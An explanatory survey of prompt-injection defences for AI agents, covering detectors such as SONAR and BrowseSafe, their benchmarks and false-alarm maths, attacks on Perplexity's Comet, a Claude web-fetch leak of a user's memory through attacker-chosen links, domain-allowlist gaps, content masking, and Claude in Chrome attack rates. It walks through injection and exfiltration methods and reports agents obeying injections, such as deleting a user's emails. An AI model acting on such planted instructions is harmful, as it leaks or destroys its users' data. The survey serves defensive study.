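Datta and colleagues built a filter called SONAR around a small model that estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. SONAR deletes sentences that conflict with the user's request far more than the rest of the text does, along with closely connected neighbours. The model can misclassify a sentence but can't carry out an instruction in it. On BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, code, questions and article summaries, attacks succeeded 26.5% to 83% of the time across the four tasks without a defence, 12% to 40.5% with DataFilter and 0% to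 15% with SONAR. These figures come from the developers of a competing filter, though they used the released version of DataFilter.

SONAR also normally removes at least one sentence from every text, even a clean one, in case a well-disguised injection has escaped its other checks. DataFilter was specifically trained to avoid this. On clean text, SONAR's deletions lowered the score for completing the user's task by an average of 4.3 percentage points. Losing a sentence from a long article may not matter, but on the coffee page the lost sentence could be the rinsing step.

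## BrowseSafe: a detector for pages read by a browser agent

A missed injection can do more damage in a browser agent than in a tool that only summarises text, because the agent uses a browser where the user may already be logged in to email and a bank. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has such an agent. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* disclosed a serious flaw in it. When a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's request.

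Chaikin and Sahib work at Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, the injected instruction was in a Reddit comment, behind a tag that hides text until the reader clicks on it. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the attacker obtained the user's email address and a one-time login code, which let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data, but that protection didn't help because the assistant was using the user's own logins.

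Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published its account a week later. It then found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again. In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described another way to attack Comet, using an image containing text too faint for a person to notice.

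Perplexity already knew about the general problem. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes a security review that Perplexity commissioned before Comet's launch. In April 2025, the reviewers showed that a web page could make the assistant send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker. Perplexity's security lead said the review helped the company close these gaps before launch, but Brave's findings show that related attacks still worked. Trail of Bits refers readers to a research paper on detecting injections for Perplexity's response.

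### A benchmark with realistic clutter

In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues at Perplexity and Purdue University (2025) presented a detector and the benchmark they used to train and test it. They objected that earlier benchmarks mostly used one-line attacks in simple text, and that tests on them reveal little about how a detector performs on a real page.

The benchmark has 14,719 pages, including 3,680 for testing. About half of the test pages contain an injection. The researchers took text from real websites, removed personal details and wrapped it in generated HTML with one of eight layouts. They based the HTML on 100,000 anonymised tool results from a working browser agent.

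BrowseSafe also adds distractors, which are harmless features that resemble an attacker's hiding places. For example, ordinary sites use hidden form fields for security tokens and hidden text for screen readers. Both clean and attacked pages have distractors, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every page that hides something. The tested models averaged about 90% balanced accuracy on pages with no distractors and 81% on pages with three. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of attacked pages they flagged and the share of clean pages they didn't flag. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

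The injections come in 11 types. The simplest are explicit commands to abandon the task. Others claim authority, try to change the agent's role, pose a hypothetical question or use a language other than English. Nearly all are meant to make the agent send data to an attacker.

The researchers also varied where they placed the injections. They hid some in comments, data attributes, form fields, accessibility attributes or text concealed by styling. For visible injections, a language model rewrote part of the page, usually a paragraph, so that the instruction fit the page's subject. DataFilter's training examples did not include this kind of attack.

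### Where the detector sits in the agent's loop

BrowseSafe checks tool results on their way back to a browser agent's model. Developers mark every tool that can return text from outsiders, such as one that reads web pages or email, and the software sends the output of those tools to the detector. The detector checks the raw content rather than a model's summary, because an injection could have influenced the summary.

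The detector is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model that has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It outputs only "yes" or "no", so it avoids the delay of a filter like DataFilter, which has to copy out the page. Models trained on attacks without distractors memorised common attack vocabulary and did poorly on realistic cases.

According to Perplexity's *BrowseSafe* documentation, the detector can read up to 16,384 tokens at once. Software splits longer pages into chunks and flags the whole page if any chunk looks malicious. This helps find an injection deep in a long page but also increases false alarms. If each chunk of a clean page has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a page of five chunks has a 4.9% chance.

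The check runs while the main model is planning, so much of its running time adds no delay. If the detector flags a page, the software replaces the tool result with a notice that it blocked the content. The agent can then try another approach and tell the user. The notice omits the injected text because that text might still influence the model or help the attacker improve the attack.

### Results on the benchmark

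Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contained an injection, and recall is the share of attacked pages that the detector flagged. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows one setting for each model. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Clean pages flagged |
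|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BrowseSafe | 97.8% | 84.1% | 90.4% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 80.1% | 86.3% | about 6% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 79.2% | 85.5% | about 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.9% | 77.6% | 85.4% | about 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.0% | 86.6% | 81.0% | about 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 99.4% | 66.4% | 79.6% | under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 98.3% | 22.1% | 36.0% | under 1% |

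BrowseSafe's median time was under a second, compared with about 2 seconds for the GPT-5 models and 23 to 36 seconds for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to classify hundreds of pages, and the researchers counted those refusals as flags.

BrowseSafe had an advantage because it was the only model trained on pages from this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues expect that most of the other models would do at least as well after the same training. They also say they set the detector's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, but their published precision and recall imply nearly 2%.

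### Visible injections are harder to detect

Across all models, average balanced accuracy was about 92% for injections in data attributes and hidden form fields, and about 75% for those in rewritten paragraphs. BrowseSafe did better on both, but it also scored lower on rewritten paragraphs. Its scores imply that it found nearly every injection in a comment and missed about a quarter of those in paragraphs. By the same calculation, roughly nine in ten of the injections it missed were in paragraphs.

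This limits how much the detector adds to Markdown conversion. BrowseSafe does best on injections in comments, data attributes and hidden form fields, which a simple text extractor already drops. It does worst on those in visible paragraphs, which the extractor keeps. The detector is more useful for text hidden by styling, which the extractor also keeps. BrowseSafe caught about 98% of these injections.

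BrowseSafe also missed about a third of the injections that used other languages. To test it on unfamiliar cases, the researchers retrained it without examples of certain websites, attack types or injection placements. F1 rose slightly to 93.5% on the unseen websites, but fell to 86.3% on the unseen attack types and 78.8% on the unseen placements.

A detector's score on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of its performance elsewhere. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on several benchmarks, with each detector's threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate. PIGuard caught 95% of injections on BIPIA but only 2% on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 86M, which came last in the table above, caught 69% on AgentDojo. Liu didn't test BrowseSafe, but eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security company Lasso got 36%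 of its attacks past BrowseSafe within hours.

A team including some of the same researchers has since built a larger benchmark and a smaller detector. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 attacked pages, each with a clean copy. Most of the injections came from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. The new text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, has 0.8 billion parameters. The team used it to protect an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from an automated attacker that could revise each injection after a failure.

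The detector blocked 95% of the original attacked pages. After up to eight attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 60% of tasks with the detector and 79% without it. After up to 64 attempts, the figures were 84% and 94%. The detector therefore slows a persistent attacker but doesn't stop one. The delay is valuable if each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or is likely to expose the attacker.

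### Why most alarms are false

About half of BrowseSafe's test pages contained an injection. On the open web the share is tiny, so false alarms can greatly outnumber correct detections even when the detector is accurate.

Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. These numbers are invented for the example. If an agent service reads a million pages, the result is:

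| | Injected pages | Clean pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |

The detector raises 9,999 false alarms and 90 true ones, or about 111 false alarms for each true one. Fewer than 1% of the flagged pages contain an injection. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = *f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b*)

where *f* is the false-alarm rate, *r* is recall and *b* is the base rate, the share of pages with an injection. Perfect recall would only improve the ratio from 111 to 100. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would improve it to about 11. At the rate found in Common Crawl, about 1 page in 124,000, the original detector would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms for each true one.

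*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in a related task, detecting agents that an attacker had already taken over. Even when 2% of cases were attacks, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

To build BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that either a classifier or a phrase search had marked as suspicious. Three language models then judged the pages and confirmed only 5.3% as real injections. That figure gives a rough idea of how few suspicious pages are real injections, but it isn't the classifier's own precision, because many of the pages came from the phrase search.

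Some subjects also cause more false alarms than others. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 above 98% on its standard test flagged about a third of harmless texts on security-related topics. An agent researching prompt injection would therefore trigger far more false alarms than one researching everyday topics.

### Blocking, warning and asking

If the software blocks every flagged page, each false alarm can block a page the agent needs. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 50 clean pages has about a 39% chance of losing at least one, assuming the alarms are independent. When Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe-Guard to block Markdown pages, it flagged 6.9% of clean ones, and the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%.

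The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent can do next. If it is looking for a recipe, it can use another site, but if it has to pay a bill on a particular site, the false alarm ends the task. Some detectors raise so many false alarms that they would make an agent almost unusable. Liu found that PIGuard, at its default threshold, flagged at least one harmless tool result in 60% of AgentDojo tasks. One was a message confirming a password change.

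A warning is less disruptive because the agent can continue. But users who see a hundred false warnings for each real one will probably learn to dismiss them. The software could warn the main model instead, although recognising an injection doesn't always stop a model from following it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages in two separate tests, asking them to detect injections in one and carry out a task in the other. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model had flagged the page in the detection test. The models didn't see their earlier verdicts during the task, so an explicit warning might have helped.

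The software can also wait to ask the user until an agent that has read a flagged page tries to do something consequential. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against fraud, recommends a similar approach, noting that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate and that a false alarm is more acceptable before a large transfer than during a routine call.

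To continue the invented example, suppose the agent tries to send, buy or delete something after 2% of the false alarms and all 90 true ones. The user would answer about 200 unnecessary questions and 90 useful ones, a ratio of roughly two to one instead of 111 to one. Like other limits on actions, this approach wouldn't catch an injection that only distorts the agent's answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a system whose interventions cause little disruption could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% to get much better recall. They also propose sending borderline pages to a slower reasoning model. That model would need to be good at clearing harmless pages, which is difficult even for recent models. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models, but it flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%,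 but missed about a fifth of the injections in HTML. These false-alarm rates would probably be lower on ordinary pages, since every clean page in the benchmark is a copy of one that attracted an attack.

### Detect first, then convert

Perplexity advises developers to give BrowseSafe the full HTML and warns that it may perform worse on extracted text. A sentence that addresses an AI system is more suspicious if the page's styling hides it, though neither fact proves an attack. Conversion to Markdown removes the styling, so the detector can use both clues only if it runs before the page is converted.

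Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by giving BrowseSafe-Guard the same pages in different formats. They checked that every version still contained the injection, so conversion couldn't affect the results by removing it. At thresholds that produced a false-alarm rate of just under 1%, the published scores imply recall of about 97% on HTML and 84% on Markdown.

Signs that text is hidden can explain only part of that gap, because only about 8% of the benchmark's injections are in hidden places. Other markup may have helped, or the detector may have learned to recognise traces of how the researchers inserted the injections. General-purpose models did not consistently do better on HTML. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on both formats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on Markdown. The case for raw HTML is therefore strongest for detectors trained on it.

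Some hidden text can be recognised as hidden only after a browser has rendered the page. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a defence that runs inside the browser and checks the final style of each element, including its opacity and whether the browser displays it. The prototype doesn't measure colour contrast, although low contrast was the most common form of concealment in the survey of 1.2 billion addresses. *PhantomLint* detected the hidden prompt in all 26 of its synthetic test documents, but only ten were web pages, all very simple.

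If the detector runs first, it can block a page over an injection that would never have reached the model. When a harmless article has an injection in an HTML comment, a converter would drop the comment and pass on the article, but a detector might reject the whole page. A developer could avoid this by converting the page anyway when the suspicious text is only in a part that the converter drops. BrowseSafe only answers yes or no, so the software would need another way to locate that text. The developer might still prefer to block the page, because a site owner who plants one injection in a comment may have planted another in the visible text.

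The order also determines where a developer can install the detector. If a fetch tool returns only Markdown, a detector that needs the original HTML has to run inside the tool, before the conversion, or download the page again and risk receiving a different version. HTML is longer and takes more time to check, but the difference is small for a model the size of BrowseSafe-Guard, which took about 0.21 seconds per page on HTML and 0.08 seconds on Markdown.

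## A leak through Claude's web fetch tool, and defences that limit what a page can cause

BrowseSafe and DataFilter can stop an injection only if they recognise it. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026), published by a developer in July 2026, describes how a website got Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to disclose its user's name, home city and employer. The injected text was a plausible request in ordinary English. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, covered the leak and Anthropic's repair on 15 July in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026). He explained that Anthropic already had a rule in ordinary code to prevent such leaks, but the attack got through a gap in it.

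### What Claude disclosed

The attack worked on claude.ai, Anthropic's general chat assistant, and not on Claude Code. Claude.ai has two forms of memory. Once a day, it condenses a user's recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user, which it adds to every new conversation. Claude can also search the full conversation history. Paul points out that people tell assistants about confidential work, personal secrets and relationship problems, so this memory can contain all of these.

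The web fetch tool only requests pages and can't fill in forms or attach files, so the address is the only part of a request that can carry data out. Any web server can log the addresses its visitors request. When Claude visited the test site, the addresses it opened revealed Paul's own details to the server, and the conversation showed the user no sign of this. One of those details, his home city, is a common answer to security questions.

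The site showed its request only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* notes that a person who clicked the same link would see a normal website. A user who checked the page first would therefore find nothing wrong.

Markdown conversion had nothing to remove, because the request was ordinary text in the body of the page and the attack didn't depend on comments, attributes or hidden elements. It depended on links, which Markdown keeps by design. The site's deception was to show different visitors different pages, which a converter can't detect because it receives only one version.

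A filter that looks for commands to override earlier instructions would also have found little to match. Paul tried some simple injections, found them unreliable, and then gave the site a believable reason to need the information. Almost all the injections in the survey of 1.2 billion addresses told the model to drop its task, whereas this one made disclosure look like part of the task. Knowing the user's request might not have helped DataFilter much either, because the user had asked Claude to visit the site and the injected text was about how to use the site.

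A detector trained on data-theft attacks might have done better, because few legitimate sites ask an AI system for personal details. Nearly all of BrowseSafe's training attacks try to send data to an attacker, but BrowseSafe did worst on injections in visible paragraphs, so it could easily have missed this one too.

### The rule about addresses and its gap

Under the rule described earlier, Claude's fetch tool could open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Paul first tried to have Claude build its own address containing a name, but the tool rejected it.

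When Anthropic released the tool to developers in September 2025, Willison (2025) examined this rule and judged that it blocked the usual way of leaking data. He also tested the version in the consumer app and concluded that an attacker couldn't use it to leak data. Ten months later, he described Paul's discovery as a hole in a design that had impressed him.

The tool counted an address as having appeared if it came from the user, from search results, or from a link on a page that the tool had already fetched. Following links lets an agent browse as a person does, but it also let the owner of a page add addresses to the permitted set. Claude couldn't write the user's details into an address of its own, but it could choose among addresses that the attacker had supplied, and the attacker could see on the server which ones it chose. Anthropic's documentation at the time listed links from fetched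 pages as permitted, so the code was working as intended, but the design rested on the mistaken assumption that a model can leak data only by writing it out.

Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. The fix blocks that route even if Claude believes what a page says. Hackaday says the change prevents the attack "for now". According to Willison, Anthropic paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already identified the problem internally.

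The fix also makes the tool less useful. Claude can no longer open a chapter from a manual's table of contents unless the chapter appears in search results or the user supplies its URL.

Willison pointed out another weakness in 2025, in applications that developers build on the tool. Many of them paste outside text, such as an email, into the user's message. The rule allows every address in that message, so whoever wrote the email can add addresses too. The results of tools that the developer runs raise the same problem. Stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages doesn't fix either problem.

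### Limiting fetches and domains

Before the leak, Anthropic advised developers to use the fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, because the address rule left some risk. Developers worried about leaks could also turn the tool off, limit the number of fetches, or restrict them to approved domains.

The tool has no default limit on fetches. Setting one reduces how much can leak, because each request can reveal something. However, a research task may need dozens of pages, and a limit that high may still allow a leak of something short, such as a name or a city.

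Willison considers the list of approved domains a much stronger control, provided that an attacker can't use any approved site to collect data. This is hard to ensure. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes several products that failed at it:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data to Anthropic's own developer service. A security company showed that an attacker could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account there.
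- The email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which gave an attacker a place to collect the contents of a user's emails.
- Salesforce's agent still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it themselves and received customer data.

Even reputable companies such as Anthropic and Google run services that let strangers receive data, so a developer has to consider what outsiders can do on a domain as well as who owns it. Approving a domain also approves all its subdomains, so approving a web host's domain could include its customers' sites.

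The code that checks the list can also contain errors. Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24052* reports that Claude Code before version 1.0.111 checked only whether a site's name began with that of a trusted domain. An attacker could register a longer name with the same beginning, and Claude Code might then contact that site without asking the user. Anthropic also warns that letters from different alphabets can look identical, so two domain names that look the same may lead to different sites.

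The model has no control over some of these lists. For example, in the version of Claude Desktop that runs on other companies' model services, Anthropic applies the same network list to the fetch tool as to the rest of the sandbox.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison calls the combination behind these leaks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything an attacker might have written), and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an injected instruction can make it collect the private data and send it away. Claude.ai had private data in its memory, and its fetch tool supplied the other two.

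In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent such leaks is to remove the agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out. A personal assistant without private data isn't much use, and an agent that reads the web or email can't avoid untrusted content. He therefore recommends removing the ability to send data out, which is usually the smallest loss. Converters and filters remove only some of the untrusted content, so an agent that relies on them still has all three. Saxton's hook removes the agent's ability to send data out once it has read a web page.

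OpenAI offers something similar in Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker. OpenAI says injections can still appear in saved copies of web pages or uploaded files and make an answer wrong. Willison likes the design because its limits don't depend on an AI system's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at higher risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful, so most users will presumably leave it off.

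The trifecta is a test for leaks only. An injection can still cause an agent without any private data to delete a file, make a payment or give a false answer.

### Hiding strangers' text from the agent

Limits on addresses restrict what an agent can do after it has read an injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, UCM, that is instead designed to keep injections from the model that chooses actions. It masks the parts of a page that outsiders wrote.

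It relies on websites normally putting all their reviews in one kind of HTML element and all their comments in another. The site's owner marks the elements whose content they can't vouch for, including advertisements and third-party listings. Before the agent sees the page, software covers each marked element with a placeholder that has an identifier and often a label such as "review". Menus, buttons and the owner's own text remain visible.

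Many tasks, such as filtering a shop's products by size, need only the visible parts. If the agent needs something from a masked element, it questions a separate, quarantined model, which reads the hidden content but can only answer questions about it. The agent specifies the element, the question and the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number or decimal between a minimum and maximum the agent sets, a date, or one choice from a list of up to ten. Software passes on the answer only if it meets these requirements, and discards the quarantined model's reasoning. Claude Code's reader model, by contrast, answers in free text, which can repeat an injected instruction.

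Suppose a user wants to know how many of a kettle's 20 reviews complain about leaks. The agent sees 20 placeholders instead of the reviews, and uses a quarantined model to check whether each review mentions a leak. One review contains an instruction to order a different kettle. Even if this instruction controls the quarantined model's output, the agent receives only a yes or a no. UCM also uses a fresh model call for each review, so the instruction can't affect the other 19 answers. An attacker who wrote *k* of the reviews can change the count by at most *k*.

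### What the guarantee covers

Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls the output of any model that reads the attacker's text. DataFilter provides no protection under that assumption, because it is a model that reads the text. UCM still keeps injected instructions away from the agent, which reads neither the hidden text nor a free-form answer about it.

This holds only if the site's owner is honest, every untrusted element has the correct label, and no bug lets a stranger's text escape from its element. UCM would not have stopped the leak from Claude, because the attacker owned the whole site. Nikolić and colleagues consider openly malicious sites unsafe with or without UCM. They suggest using UCM on a list of trusted domains and detectors and similar defences elsewhere.

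Most injections in the Common Crawl part of the survey were in content the site's operator controlled, so the guarantee would not cover them. UCM is better suited to attacks like the Reddit comment that misled Comet.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false answers. An attacker can still make the quarantined model return a wrong number or a wrong yes, and the agent may act on it. To see how much harm this could do, Nikolić and colleagues had a model look for attacks on GitLab, a site where programmers share code, assuming the attacker could choose every answer. Most of the attacks it found would only have interfered with the user's task. In two more serious attacks, the agent could change the wrong project or give the wrong person access. Both require the attacker to guess the user's task in advance. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the possible matches together, since two positive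 answers may indicate tampering. Systems can also ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

### Security in tests

Nikolić and colleagues tested UCM with GitLab attacks from the WASP benchmark. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers wrote stronger ones and changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the text containing the injection. The tests covered 12 attacker goals, such as deleting a project. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

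| Defence | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 17% ± 8 | 100% | 97% ± 5 |
| WASP's defensive prompt | 8% ± 8 | 100% | 100% |
| UCM | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Twelve failed attacks are too few to prove much by themselves, as in Saxton's test. The main argument for UCM is that the agent can't follow text it never receives. The test is a useful check that the software does keep the text out.

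The researchers then marked the element containing the injection as trusted, and attack success rose to 6% (± 5). They think the rate may have stayed below the undefended rate because the agent's prompt still warned about malicious content. In their view, a single wrong label reduces UCM to roughly the level of defences with no guarantee.

Labelling a site by hand takes little work. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules each for GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com. For sites whose owners don't provide labels, they had a model infer them from the page's structure. They first replaced all the text with placeholders giving its length, so that an injection couldn't influence the labelling. The published figures imply that the model missed none of the types of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. These automatic labels are useful but can't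 guarantee protection, because an attacker needs only one unmasked element.

*Secure-CUA* (October 2026) also uses hand-written rules to mask untrusted parts of a page. It removes the masked text from the accessibility information that some agents read alongside the screen image, since an injection could otherwise reach the agent there. Its placeholders still reveal the approximate length of the masked text, and an attacker can control that length.

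### Tasks that need a stranger's words

UCM had little effect on task success where short answers were enough. Nikolić and colleagues tested it on 100 tasks across ten websites they built, including a bank, a shop and a forum. Half of the tasks required information from masked elements. Three models, including the since-superseded GPT-5.4, did about as well with UCM as without it on both halves. Their median cost per task rose by 5% to 84%, with the larger increases on tasks where the agent had to query the quarantined model. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because masking removed clutter.

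GitLab was harder, and agents declared four of the 41 kinds of task tested there impossible with UCM. Three required details about contributors, such as names or email addresses, and the fourth required editing a title in a project's code. Each depended on free text from a masked element, which UCM's answer types can't express. For the same reason, an agent can't report which new feature a user has requested in a masked post.

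As a fallback, the researchers let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first. The agents then did as well as they had without UCM, but their security now depended on the user noticing anything malicious, which people are not very good at. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused. Approving a short text is a different task, but users who do it often will probably also become careless.

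This limitation matters more for a fetch tool than four tasks out of 41 would suggest, because people often use these tools to summarise pages, which requires free text. UCM allows free text when the site's owner wrote the page, so an agent could summarise a newspaper article while the readers' comments stayed hidden. The agent couldn't summarise a forum thread without the user's approval. On an unfamiliar site, where there may be no reason to trust the owner, UCM would have to mask everything.

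### A guarantee compared with a detection rate

A filter lets the agent read free text from any site, without requiring an honest owner or labelled pages. But its protection is only statistical, and it weakens as the attacker keeps trying, as happened with BrowseSafe-Guard. With UCM, further attempts don't help the attacker get instructions to the agent, provided the labels are correct and the other conditions hold.

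Filters and fixed rules also fail in different ways. A filter misses some attacks unpredictably, and retraining it on those attacks may not help with the next ones. Anyone who finds a gap in a fixed rule can keep exploiting it, but once the developer knows about the gap, they can close it completely, as Anthropic did by stopping its tool from following links on fetched pages. Testing a filter on more attacks gives a better estimate of how often it fails. For a fixed rule, it is more useful to look for harmful actions the rule allows, because code can enforce the rule correctly and still permit a leak.

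## Anthropic's browser agent and the case for partial defences

A filter only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, so a developer who uses one still has to decide how much to let the agent do. Anthropic has had to make this decision for Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that reads pages, clicks links and fills in forms, using accounts the user is already logged in to. Since August 2025, Anthropic has repeatedly published attack success rates for the extension and for Claude Cowork, which can also control a browser. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Browser Agent Faces 31.5% Hijack Rate Pre-Safeguards* reports that OpenAI and Google have released less comprehensive data.

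### Six results that do not form a series

The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Published | Model | Attacks | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| August 2025 | Claude in the first pilot | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Automated, 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios | 0.49% | 0.08% |
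| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers, 129 scenarios | 3.7% | 0% |
| Later in 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Professional red-teamers, 110 scenarios | 2.6% | 0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). In one test, an email disguised as a notice from the user's employer contained a request for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic then improved the system prompt, blocked some kinds of site, such as financial services, and began testing classifiers. It also tested four types of browser-specific attack, including invisible form fields and text in a tab's title. The new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%.

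For the November test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work. Anthropic rounded the 1.4% to 1% and said that even 1% was a meaningful risk. In February, it reported results from an expanded version of the test, with fewer attempts in each scenario.

The 0.49% figure from February and the 31.5% figure from May come from different tests, so the increase does not mean that Claude became 60 times easier to attack. Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on the earlier, automated test, so Anthropic replaced the test. For the new one, professional red-teamers developed stronger attacks against Opus 4.7 on more complex websites, and Anthropic then ran those attacks against its other models.

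Anthropic also changed how it counted attacks. In the three tests from November to May, it counted only attacks that the model had seen. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, it used only environments in which the model always saw the attack. The November and February figures are for models without extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting), and the later figures are for models with it.

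The term "safeguards" also refers to different defences. By May, these were mainly probes, small detectors that use the model's internal representations to look for injections in each tool result. If a probe finds a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. The July figure is for auto mode, which adds a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

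This explains most of the disagreement about how well the safeguards protected Opus 4.8. In the original results, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, and at least once in 3.9% of scenarios. ThreatCluster gives about 1%, which may be a rounded version of the same result. In July, Anthropic published a rate of 0.08% for the same model in auto mode, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Anthropic's user guide, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, also gives a rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, but it describes a test that combines known techniques, which sounds more like the older automated test.

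### What training gained and what classifiers gained

The November results make it possible to separate the two, because Anthropic tested several models with both its old and its improved safeguards.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Switching from Sonnet 4 to the newer Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate by about 30% with either set of safeguards, while switching from the old safeguards to the improved ones cut it by about 81% with either model. Most of the reduction in this test came from the classifiers and the way Claude responded to their warnings.

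Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the stronger attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, and 16.7% of the time with the best safeguards from November 2025. Those safeguards had prevented more than 80% of successful attacks in the old test, but prevented about 5% in the new one. The stronger attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards, so newer training reduced their success rate far more than the old classifiers did.

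For Opus 4.8, the newer classifiers in the May 2026 safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. The safeguards were less effective outside the browser, cutting the rate from 7.0% to 2.1% in coding tasks and from 7.1% to 5.1% when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

Training gains are also uneven. On the 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview but 29.7% of the time against the later Mythos 5. The rate was 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.7% for the later Opus 5. Anthropic kept the test environments out of training, but it adds every attack that succeeds against a current model to a training library. Later models may therefore have learned from similar attacks, and part of their improvement could be familiarity with one style of attack.

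Anthropic also accepts some missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms. Out of nearly 3,900 attempts in the February browser test, the classifiers it introduced with Opus 4.6 let through about three, compared with about one for the previous version. In real use, the new classifiers raised false alarms one-fifteenth as often. This is probably a good trade-off for a detector that checks every page its users' agents read.

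*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that safeguards are a patch applied at deployment and may not make up for a less robust model. Claude Cowork always runs probes, so its users never face the rate without safeguards. But a developer who builds a separate browser agent on the same model may be much closer to that rate, depending on what protection they add.

### What zero successes can show

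The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the July result as a big deal but noted that the zero applies only in auto mode. The sample is large enough to rule out a high success rate on attacks like these. If 2.3% of such scenarios contained an attack that worked, a test of 129 scenarios would still find no successful attacks about 5% of the time. Counting all 1,290 attempts doesn't tighten this estimate much, because the ten attempts in each scenario have a lot in common.

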